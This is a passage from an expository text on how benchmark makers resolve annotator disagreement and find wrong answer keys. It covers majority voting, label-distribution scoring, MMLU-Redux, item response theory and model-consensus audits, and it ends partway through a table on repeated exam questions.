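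Gains in individual accuracy can exaggerate the value of discussion. Suppose the three validators who are each right 80% of the time discuss every item and then adopt the majority view. Their individual accuracy rises to 89.6%, and the share of items on which they are unanimous rises from 52% to 100%, but a vote before the discussion would have produced the same answers. *MicroTalk*'s comparison with voting is therefore more useful to a benchmark maker than the 20% improvement.

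Following the majority is unlikely to explain the Codenames result. If three people are each right 66.7% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of them is right only about 74% of the time.

Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) questioned an assumption behind *MicroTalk* and similar work, that every disagreement can be resolved. In one objective task and one subjective task, they again found that discussion could raise accuracy. But whether workers could settle a case depended on how much and why they initially disagreed, and on the amount and quality of their discussion.

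These experiments are good evidence that discussion can raise accuracy when a question has a clear answer and one person can point out what another missed. They are weaker evidence that discussion helps with expert benchmarks, because the participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need little specialist knowledge.

Benchmark makers who settle disagreements by discussion should store the labels from before and after it. An independent expert could then check a sample of the changed labels and count how many improved.

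### A third annotator or an expert

Many benchmark makers start with two annotators and call in a third only if they disagree. For yes-or-no decisions, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with fewer labels. Two validators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on 32% of items, so the average item needs 2.32 labels instead of three.

The calculation assumes that the third annotator does not see the others' decisions. For *SATA-BENCH*, whose questions have several correct options, the third annotator saw both earlier decisions, the original answer, and anonymous answers from four language models. This information lets the third annotator weigh the arguments on each side, but it means their vote is no longer independent.

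The first two annotators also had the original answer and the models' answers, though they were told to try each question themselves before looking. The models' answers came from Claude 3.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 and an OpenAI model, and *SATA-BENCH* later tested the same models or closely related ones. If the models' answers influenced the annotators, the final keys may favour those models.

The paper gives two versions of the procedure. According to the appendix, at least two annotators reviewed each of 1,650 questions, and a third settled disagreements. According to the main text, three annotators reviewed every question, and any without full consensus were excluded. The appendix also lists 47 questions removed for ambiguity or disagreement and another 46 for quality problems. That would leave 1,557 questions, but the benchmark has 1,604.

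An expert adjudicator can do better than a third annotator of the same standard as the first two. If an expert settles the disputed 32% of items and is right on 95% of them, overall accuracy is 94.4%, compared with 89.6% with a third annotator. The expert also only has to review the items on which the annotators disagreed.

An adjudicator who sees only disputed items never sees the items on which both annotators made the same mistake. These make up 4% of all items if the annotators' errors are independent, and 11% if a shared misconception affects 10% of the items. A benchmark maker can estimate the real figure by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of undisputed items, without saying which items were disputed.

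### Discarding disputed items

A benchmark maker with plenty of questions can drop the disputed ones. The following table compares this rule with the others for yes-or-no decisions by validators who are each right 80% of the time. In the last two columns, half of their errors come from a misconception they all share.

| Rule | Kept, independent errors | Right among those kept | Kept, shared misconception | Right among those kept |
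|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 100% | 89.6% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Two, plus a third if they disagree | 100% | 89.6% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Two, plus an expert if they disagree | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Two, discarding disagreements | 68% | 94.1% | 82% | 86.5% |
| Three, discarding unless unanimous | 52% | 98.5% | 73% | 86.2% |

The Dawid and Skene model would add nothing here, because the validators are equally reliable. If their errors are independent, discarding every item on which they disagree removes many items but leaves a much cleaner set. If they share a misconception, the same rule gives a slightly worse set than majority voting, because it discards many items that the majority got right and keeps every item that all three validators got wrong.

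Tabassum and colleagues used strict consensus to create answer keys for Urdu exam questions that had none. They assigned two annotators to each of 17,565 questions and kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither flagged a problem or marked it "unsure". This left 14,459 questions, or 82.3%.

| Reason for exclusion | Questions | Share of exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators chose different answers | 1,611 | 51.9% |
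| An annotator flagged a problem | 1,247 | 40.1% |
| An annotator was unsure | 243 | 7.8% |
| Only one annotator responded | 5 | 0.2% |

The flagged questions mostly had corrupted text or malformed options, so removing them was an easy decision. The 1,611 disagreements are harder to judge because some of those questions probably had two defensible answers, while others may have been sound questions that one annotator got wrong. The annotators could search the web, but their target of 15 to 30 seconds per question makes mistakes likely. An expert could have reviewed all the disputed questions in about 54 hours, at two minutes each, and could probably have saved many of them.

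Strict consensus tends to remove hard questions along with bad ones. Suppose a set of 1,000 sound four-option questions has 800 easy ones, which each annotator answers correctly 98% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which each answers correctly 60% of the time. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the distractors, two annotators will agree on about 768 of the easy questions and 83 of the hard ones. Keeping only those questions reduces the share of hard ones from 20% to just under 10%. About one in eight of the remaining hard questions will have a wrong key because both annotators chose the same distractor.

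This is a particular problem for a benchmark of regional knowledge. The guidelines for *URDUMMLU* told annotators to mark a question "unsure" if it needed specialist knowledge they couldn't quickly find, and gave fine points of Islamic law and obscure regional history as examples. Such questions help distinguish the benchmark from translations of English tests. Only 243 questions were excluded because an annotator was unsure, but specialist questions may also account for many of the disagreements. Counting the exclusions by subject would show whether they do.

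A later check found possible errors that the consensus rule could not have caught. Tabassum and colleagues combined the surviving exam questions with others from websites that published answers, then grouped near-duplicates. They removed 820 groups with conflicting answers, which were more than half of all groups containing more than one question. Some conflicts may have arisen because the questions differed in one crucial word, and others because a website's answer was wrong. But comparing near-duplicates can expose a wrong key even when both annotators chose it, and it needs no further annotators.

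## Telling annotation errors from reasonable disagreement

Unless they discard every disputed item, benchmark makers need to find out why the annotators disagreed. If one annotator was careless, the item needs a corrected label, but if both answers are defensible, it may not suit a single answer key.

### Four causes of conflicting labels

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from survey research and psychological testing to data labelling. It includes examples of four common causes of conflicting labels.

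| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next | Asking the same person again |
| Missing knowledge | An annotator with no medical training always marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures | Supplying the missing fact |
| An underspecified question | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk | Rewording the sentence |
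| A difference in judgement | Two annotators always disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive | Nothing, if both already understand the remark and its setting in the same way |

Having the same annotator label an item twice can expose a slip, because the answer changes. It can't separate missing knowledge from a difference in judgement, since the answer stays the same in both cases. Annotators' reasons are better at separating them, because someone who has never heard that vitamin D affects bones will explain the label differently from someone who knows the research and doubts it.

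The causes can also overlap. Part of the dispute over "You're being ridiculous" might disappear if the question said who was speaking to whom.

### The argument against a single key

Several researchers have argued that benchmarks often have no good reason to give an item just one key. Their argument has four premises:

1. On many items, competent and attentive annotators choose different labels.
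2. The disagreement remains when researchers collect more labels or supply more context.
3. More than one of those labels is defensible.
4. A single key gives no credit for the other defensible labels and hides how divided the annotators were.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of labelling sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, as in e-SNLI. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 crowd workers rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

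If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one cluster around the true answer. The researchers fitted one bell curve to most of the ratings, then a mixture that could use several curves, and tested both on ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of them the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped predict the held-back ratings. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful.

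Giving workers more context did not reduce their disagreement. In a separate experiment, the average variance of the ratings was 0.34 when workers compared two words, 0.41 when they compared two sentences, and 0.56 when they also saw a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort to read.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected even more labels per item, with 100 for each of the 4,645 items in their dataset, ChaosNLI. They blocked workers who did badly on hidden items with known answers. They chose 3,113 of the items from SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label.

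| First sentence, shortened | Second sentence, shortened | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking two pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

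The parachute item stayed evenly divided, which supports the argument against a single key. The headphones and pistols items do not support it, because with more labels each got a near-unanimous answer opposite to the original key. Overall, the majority label changed on 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the chosen MNLI items. These rates are high because the chosen items were already contested. The changes affect about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from.

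An answer key based on a hundred labels per item can still change when different people do the labeling. Nie and colleagues had a new group label 200 items from each source, again collecting 100 labels per item. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MNLI items, so the key for about one in seven of those MNLI items depended on which group labeled them.

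Language models of the time were about 90% accurate on the items annotators agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least. Nie and colleagues therefore doubted that further gains on the contested items would mean much, and proposed comparing models with the whole distribution of human labels.

Plank (2022) extended the argument to other language and image tasks in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, a position paper with no newly collected labels. The paper introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors. Plank accepts a single key for a question like "What is the capital of Italy?" but not for "Is this comment toxic?". Plank also urges dataset makers to publish every annotator's labels along with any combined label.

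The weakest premise is that more than one of the labels is defensible. A disagreement like the one about Reno and Los Angeles can persist across samples even though one side is wrong. Large samples can show that random slips aren't the main cause of a split, but the cause may still be widespread ignorance.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from defensible labels by asking annotators for their reasons and then having them reconsider those reasons. Four annotators with a background in computational linguistics labelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

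At least a month later, the same four people saw all the anonymized label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

A label counts as an error for an item if none of the annotators who chose it approves their own explanation in the second round. Approval from the other annotators does not affect the result.

In one item, the first sentence says that "they" made little effort to convert local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one of them also chose entailment, with an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand". The explanation was unrelated to the item and everyone rejected it, including its writer, so the entailment label looks like a simple mistake.

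Another item is harder to classify. Its first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and its second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation. Contradiction still counts as an error under the rule, although two of the other three annotators approved the explanation.

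The annotators had given the 500 items 878 different labels, or 1.76 per item. By the rule, 129 of these (14.7%) were errors, leaving 1.50 labels per item. Entailment and contradiction each accounted for 53 errors and neutral for only 23, although neutral was the most common label. Slips therefore caused some of the disagreement, but many items still had two or more labels that at least one annotator defended a month later. The paper also reports that 188 items were "self-identified as errors". This count can't be based on the same rule, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. It probably covers items with at least one explanation that its writer rejected.

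The rule works better for slips than for missing knowledge. An annotator who was misinformed in the first round will probably still be misinformed in the second and approve the explanation again. The rule may also remove defensible labels, because an annotator who sees three people arguing for another answer may give up a reasonable minority view.

It also favours popular labels. Writers failed to approve about 11% of their own explanations. If this happened at random, a label with one writer would have an 11% chance of counting as an error, compared with about 0.15% for a label with three writers.

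Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data and found that self-rejection depended much more on the annotator than on the item. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own explanations, compared with about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above average and 2% for one a standard deviation below. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that the number of "errors" partly reflects how self-critical each annotator was.

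Chew and colleagues read the overall pattern as evidence that the annotators held stable, differing interpretations. They acknowledge that shared habits or unequal expertise could produce the same pattern, so their analysis does not show that all the conflicting labels were reasonable.

### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether cheaper methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if every error comes before every sound label and about 15 if the order is random.

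| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 21 | 17.6 |
| Datamaps, based on a small model's confidence in each label during training | 24 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 | 31.3 |
| Fewest votes among ChaosNLI's 100 workers | 35 | 32.5 |
| Fewest votes among VariErr's four annotators | 42 | 40.8 |
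| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 did nearly as well as the other annotators near the top of its list, but worse further down. The best average precision, 50.4, came from ranking labels by the number of VariErr annotators who chose them and using Datamaps to break ties. Vote counts have a built-in advantage, because the rule for errors makes it unlikely that a label chosen by several annotators will count as an error.

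*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the human explanations with ones that open-weight language models wrote and checked. Its best average precision was 26.8, below GPT-4's result. The models generated explanations for nearly every label, including many that no annotator had chosen, which left far more explanations to reject at the checking stage. All the models in these two studies are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

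In EVADE, Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the VariErr labels, with and without those that annotators had given and later rejected, and compared the models' predictions with ChaosNLI's distributions on other items. Removing the supposed errors made the predictions match the distributions less closely. Some of the labels that VariErr counts as errors may have been reasonable, or the ChaosNLI crowd may have made similar mistakes, in which case its distribution is a poor standard for identifying errors.

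### Scoring models against label distributions

Researchers who reject single keys need another way to score models. Suppose 60% of annotators label an item as entailment and 40% as neutral. One model assigns a probability of 100% to entailment, while another assigns 45% to entailment and 55% to neutral. Accuracy against the majority label gives the first model full credit and the second none.

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two distributions and halves the result:

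½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

where *p*ₖ is the share of annotators who chose label *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it. Zero is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The confident model scores 0.40 and the hesitant one 0.15, so the ranking is reversed.

Total variation distance ignores the order of the labels. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgements of how urgently a patient needs care, has four ordered levels from A to D and also uses Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the levels are. If every rater chooses B, a model that always answers C has a Wasserstein distance of 1 and one that always answers D has a distance of 2, while total variation is 1 for both. Raters torn between neighbouring levels can choose both, and each level then gets half a vote.

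*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used distances of this kind on four datasets. The organisers had previously used cross-entropy, a standard machine-learning measure, but dropped it after research showed that it could give counterintuitive results. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would give, or both.

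On VariErr, one of the datasets, the best system's average distance from the annotators' label distributions was 0.233, compared with 0.595 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution. The top three teams overall each predicted individual annotators' responses and then combined the predictions. But the test used the same annotators as the training data, so it does not show whether the systems could predict other people's responses. It also used only VariErr's first-round labels, including the 129 that the annotators who gave them later rejected, so a system could earn credit for predicting mistakes.

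Distances between label distributions also need a human baseline, because a small group of annotators gives only a rough estimate of the wider distribution. If a population is evenly split between two labels, the share choosing either label will differ from one half by an average of 0.19 among four randomly chosen people and 0.04 among a hundred. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) provides such a baseline. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, GPT-5's labels were 0.47 from the human distribution, which is less poor than it seems because two groups of the human annotators were 0.35 from each other.

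*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, when the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of annotators' labels is itself the correct answer. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that scores based on this distribution measure whether a model's probabilities match people's labels, not whether the model makes good decisions. This objection is strong for any task in which somebody has to act on the answer. A sensible compromise is to score both the match and the decisions, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does for inferences from text and images.

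### The case for rewriting or removing contested items

The opposing view is that a benchmark needs answers that can be scored, so its makers should rewrite or remove contested items. Supporters can point out that an exam board wouldn't keep a question with two right answers just because the disagreement was interesting.

Persistent disagreement is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light because they wanted to know what people infer in everyday life. They added context about the scene but did not specify how certain an inference had to be. In the headphones item, someone who asks what must be true will choose neutral, because the headphones might be silent, while someone who asks what is probably true will choose entailment. A question that specified which standard to apply could have a single key.

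Linguists were already arguing over how to define textual inference when the task was new. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Zaenen and colleagues called in 2005 for a more precise definition of which inferences counted. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators and that models should learn the inferences people make in practice. Rewriting a question to ask precisely about logical necessity therefore has a drawback, because the question no longer tests ordinary understanding.

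Plank objects that removing items wastes data and can make trained models worse, though this matters less for a benchmark, which is not meant for training. The more serious problem is that removal tends to take out hard questions along with faulty ones, as does requiring strict consensus between validators.

Chew and colleagues suggest using the source of the disagreement to choose between a single key and separate labels. If some items confuse nearly everyone, a single key is defensible and the money is best spent on clearer items and instructions. If the same annotators keep disagreeing in the same ways, it is better to keep their separate labels.

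### A factual, a medical and a moral item

Reno is farther west than Los Angeles. If 80% of annotators asked which city is farther west choose Los Angeles and the rest choose Reno, a model that gives Reno a probability of 100% has a total variation distance of 0.8 from the human labels, while a model that is certain of Los Angeles has a distance of only 0.2. Scoring against the distribution of labels would reward a common mistake, so this item should have one key, taken from a map. Specialists can also dispute factual keys, as they have with biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge. Those disputes should be resolved with better evidence or a clearer question, not by counting votes.

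A medical item might describe a patient with a fever and a cough and ask whether they need care at home, an appointment this week, an appointment today or an emergency department. Some clinicians may disagree because the item omits the patient's age or breathing rate, which a rewrite can fix. Others may still disagree after the rewrite because they accept different levels of risk. Removing every item that causes this kind of disagreement would leave a test of obvious emergencies and colds, which would reveal little about the borderline cases where advice is most useful.

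Matching the distribution of clinicians' answers is not enough either. If 70% of clinicians would see the patient today and 30% would recommend care at home, a model could match them perfectly by recommending care at home for three out of ten identical patients, chosen at random. A better scoring method would accept both answers, give no credit for clearly unsafe ones, and report the model's distance from the clinicians' distribution separately.

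In the moral item, a woman promised her dying father that she would never sell the family house. Years later, she could pay for her son's education by selling it, and annotators must judge whether that would be wrong. They might agree on every fact and still differ over how much a promise to the dead should count. If the majority answer were the only key, the benchmark would measure agreement with most of the people its makers happened to recruit. A distribution would describe those people's opinions more fully, but 60% support for selling would not make it right or determine how right it is.

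Benchmark makers could rewrite a contested moral question to ask what a particular moral theory implies, or what share of adults in a given country would approve. Either version could have an answer key, but it would test knowledge of philosophy or public opinion instead of moral judgement. Removing contested items would leave only uncontested questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Benchmark makers who want to keep the original question can compare a model's answers with those of a described group of people, but they should report the result as similarity, not accuracy.

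## Finding wrong answer keys after release

Even when a question has one right answer, as the question about Reno does, its released key can be wrong. Anyone can look for wrong keys once a benchmark is public, and they can use the answers of the models tested since its release, which the benchmark's makers didn't have.

Auditors mainly use four methods.

| Method | What makes an item suspect | Wrong keys it tends to miss |
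|---|---|---|
| Expert relabelling | A specialist reads the item and rejects the key | Keys outside the sample, and keys that match the specialist's own mistake |
| Response statistics | Strong models match the key less often than weak ones | Keys that all models match or all models reject |
| Model consensus | Every model gives the same answer, and it isn't the key | Keys on which even one model breaks ranks |
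| Repeated questions | The same question has a different answer elsewhere | Keys for questions that appear once, or with the same mistake each time |

### Expert relabelling

MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, which students collected from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts from the paper's own team checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. These 5,700 questions make up MMLU-Redux.

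The annotators first searched the web for each question. If they found it in a credible source, they compared the source's answer with MMLU's key and used their judgement to decide which to accept. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar sources. They checked the wording, then the number of correct options, and finally the key.

| Fault | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
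|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | The stem refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | Faulty text processing has split one option into two | 0.44% |
| No correct option | Someone cut five options to four and lost the right one | 0.62% |
| More than one correct option | A distractor is a synonym of the keyed answer | 1.54% |
| Another option is correct | The source gives B, but MMLU has C | 1.42% |

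These add up to the paper's estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Only the third and fifth rows cover questions with wrong keys, and together they come to 2.04%, or about 290 questions in the full test. The true share of wrong keys may be somewhat higher, because a question with both unclear wording and a wrong key would count as unclear.

Faults were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, the annotators found fault with 57 of the 100 questions, and in 33 of those the correct answer was a different option from the one in the key. Many of the 33 were easy questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that someone garbled the answers when extracting them from a textbook. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no faults.

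The estimate for the whole test depends a good deal on professional law. Only 18 of its 100 sampled questions were faulty, but it is by far the largest subject, with 1,534 questions, so it accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors. Eleven of the 18 had more than one correct option, and the questions often do not say which jurisdiction's law applies. If the annotators had accepted six more law questions, the overall estimate would have fallen from 6.5% to 5.8%.

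Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error. Three annotators labelled questions from five error-prone subjects, and their agreement on the type of fault (kappa) ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 0.96 for formal logic, with virology at 0.67. Some keys are hard to settle even with research. One question is about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, and two reputable sources gave conflicting answers.

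Vendrow and colleagues published cleaned versions of existing tests in 2025, which they called "platinum" benchmarks. But few benchmarks are cleaned this way. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) argues that reviewing every item by hand costs too much when a benchmark has thousands of questions in dozens of specialised fields. The other three methods give experts a shorter list of questions to read.

### Response statistics

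Strong test-takers should choose the key more often than weak ones. Distractor analysis relies on this to find bad options, and auditors can use it to find wrong keys, with AI models as the test-takers.

*Fantastic Bugs* uses three statistics based on which models got which questions right. Item–total correlation measures whether models that get an item right also do well on the whole test. Tetrachoric correlation and the scalability coefficient measure whether models that get one item right tend to get others right. If the average score is a good summary of a single ability, and a few milder assumptions hold, none of these values should be negative. When an item has a negative value, a language model reads the question, the key and some sample answers and suggests what is wrong. A human expert then makes the decision.

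The researchers tried this on nine benchmarks, including tests of medical reasoning, mathematics and Thai. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, in the benchmark where the method worked best, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions (84%) were faulty. The share was lower in the other eight.

The 84% also includes ambiguous questions and failures of the grading program, such as rejecting "$4.00" when the stored answer is "4". Only a local expert would notice some faults. In a Thai exam, for example, scanning software misread the numeral ๗ (seven) as ๓ (three), which changed the question and made its key wrong.

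On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, people had already marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty. Many of these appeared near the top of each of the three statistics' lists, with few more further down. The statistics ranked different faulty questions highly, so an auditor who uses only one will miss faults that another would catch. All three can mislead if a benchmark tests several unrelated abilities, because a sound question about one ability may correlate negatively with the other questions.

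#### The four-parameter curve

Land and Bikel use a more elaborate method from item response theory, a branch of educational measurement that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of items together. Their model gives the probability that a model with ability θ matches an item's key:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*s*(θ − *b*))).

The four parameters describe the item:

- *b* is its difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
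- *s* is the steepness of the curve, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.
- *c* is the floor, the probability that a very weak model matches the key.
- *d* is the ceiling, the probability that a very strong model does.

A sound item usually has a ceiling near 1, because a strong enough model will almost always find the answer. If the key is wrong, strong models will rarely choose it, and the ceiling will be near 0.

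The obvious test is to estimate *d* for each item and look for low values. This works fairly well, but the estimates bunch at the two extremes, which makes it hard to rank the suspect items. The fitting procedure can also converge on a poor solution. One item with a wrong key got a ceiling of 0.73, too high to look very suspicious.

Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0, and check which makes the observed answers more likely. The following invented example has five models and a four-option item, with *s* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25 for both curves.

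| Model's ability | Chance of matching the key if *d* = 1 | Chance if *d* = 0 | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% | Yes |
| −1 | 34% | 22% | No |
| 0 | 63% | 13% | No |
| 1 | 91% | 3% | No |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% | No |

The likelihood of these five results is the weakest model's chance of matching the key multiplied by each of the other models' chances of missing it. This is about 0.00008 with *d* = 1 and about 0.16 with *d* = 0, which is some 2,000 times higher, so the item's key looks wrong.

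The real method fits *s*, *b* and *c* separately for each ceiling. This narrows the difference, because a rising curve can partly account for the misses by treating the item as very hard. The final score is the falling curve's log-likelihood minus the rising curve's, averaged over the models. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test how well models judge other models' answers, and the other three are factual multiple-choice tests. The score was positive for 874 items. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, 95% had wrong keys, not counting items judged to be a matter of opinion.

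The 95% is not fully independent of the models' judgments, because another model, GPT-5.4, assigned the labels behind it. GPT-5.4 combined several strong models' opinions of the keyed answer and the main alternative, then decided whether the key was wrong. The method flags items on which strong models reject the key, so if they share a misconception, it will flag the item and GPT-5.4 will probably confirm the flag. Land and Bikel also treated every item in one expert-written science benchmark as correctly keyed when they calculated these figures, because only specialists could judge those items.

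They read flagged items by hand, and some of the keys are plainly wrong. In one item, the answer marked as better is that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The method finds real errors, but human experts would have to check a sample of the 200 to show how close the true figure is to 95%.

Much simpler methods do almost as well at the top of the list. Counting how many of the ten best models chose an answer other than the key gave 91.5% for the top 200, compared with 73.5% when all models were counted. This suggests that an auditor with few resources should start with the strongest models' answers.

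An auditor with only one model can use the probabilities it assigns to the options, but this is a much weaker signal. Song and Park compared their probability measures with MMLU-Redux on 373 questions that both had covered. MMLU-Redux's experts had found fault with nine of these questions, and each measure caught between two and four of the nine.

Land and Bikel's curve can't help find a wrong key when all the models give the same answer, because strong and weak models don't differ on that item. They removed 1,685 such items before fitting. Every model chose the key on most of these, but on a few every model rejected it, and those few deserve a separate audit.

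### Model consensus

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used unanimous rejection by models as their only test for suspect answer keys. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

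The key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could resolve. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other. Even if the key were right in all six unresolved cases, 91% of the flags would have been correct.

One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

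Consensus is much worse at finding every wrong key. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. A single dissenting model is enough to make it miss a wrong key, and twelve models seldom all agree. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that even models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro can give very different answers.

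The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many wrong keys both missed. MMLU-Redux's experts found 85 and consensus found 63, with 34 in both lists, for a total of 114 different keys. Consensus therefore found 40% of the keys that the experts had found. If both searches covered all 5,406 questions and each was equally likely to find any wrong key, consensus should also have found about 40% of all the wrong keys. The total would then be 63 / 0.40, or about 158, leaving 44 undiscovered. The real number could be higher, since some errors are obvious to both people and models and would turn up in both lists.

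#### When every model is wrong

The success rate on MMLU depends on strong models and fairly easy questions. On harder questions, models may choose the same wrong answer because they have learned the same misconception or because the same distractor misled them.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this tendency on MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. Three models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 questions (8.9%), although only two of them gave a readable answer on 17 of these. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of answers. The paper therefore calls the 134 questions only "candidates" for wrong keys.

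*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers differed from the key. On MedXpertQA, which is meant to challenge specialists, 79.0% did. Some of the keys are surely wrong, but wrong keys are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches on MedXpertQA.

When all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key can be very likely wrong on one benchmark but probably right on another. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has 20 wrong keys, and this kind of agreement flags eight of them. If the models also share a wrong answer on just one of the 980 sound items, eight of the nine flagged keys are wrong. If they share a wrong answer on 5% of the sound items, 49 correct keys are flagged as well, and only 14% of the flagged keys are wrong.

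*Unanimously Wrong* describes a follow-up that could help sort the flagged items. When the researchers showed the models retrieved evidence against their shared answer, the majority gave up 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Merely telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested. Even with the evidence, most wrong answers stayed the same, so an expert still has to read the items.

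In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) applied a looser rule to 3,076 medical questions from four benchmarks. They flagged a question if none of their twelve main models chose the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. They then read the flagged questions to look for recurring patterns.

Models can also miss an item for reasons unrelated to its key. In the statistics exams of *Beyond Accuracy*, two of the questions that nearly every model missed had wrong keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to an earlier question that the models had not seen.

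An auditor could have a model read the flagged items first, but the model needs testing before anyone relies on its verdicts. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of everyday knowledge about Taiwan and required three model judges to approve each item. Two of the judges approved 99% and 92% of the items they saw, while the third approved 36%, so the third made nearly all the decisions. The team then tested ten candidate judges on items with planted faults, including wrong keys, and every competent candidate caught all of the faults. A judge that misses planted faults is clearly not worth using, though natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

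### Repeated questions

Exam boards often reuse questions, so auditors can compare the keys given to the same question without asking any person or model for an opinion. Huang and colleagues did this with fifteen years of national exams from Taiwan, which supplied the other half of their benchmark. It has 255,854 four-option questions in 148 subjects, from pharmacology to constitutional law.

They looked for questions with the same stem and the same set of options, in any order, and found 31,312 groups. The keys agreed in 99.91% of them. In the other 27 groups, the researchers looked into every conflict:

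| Cause | Groups |
|---|---|
| The question depended on a figure missing from the text | 14 |
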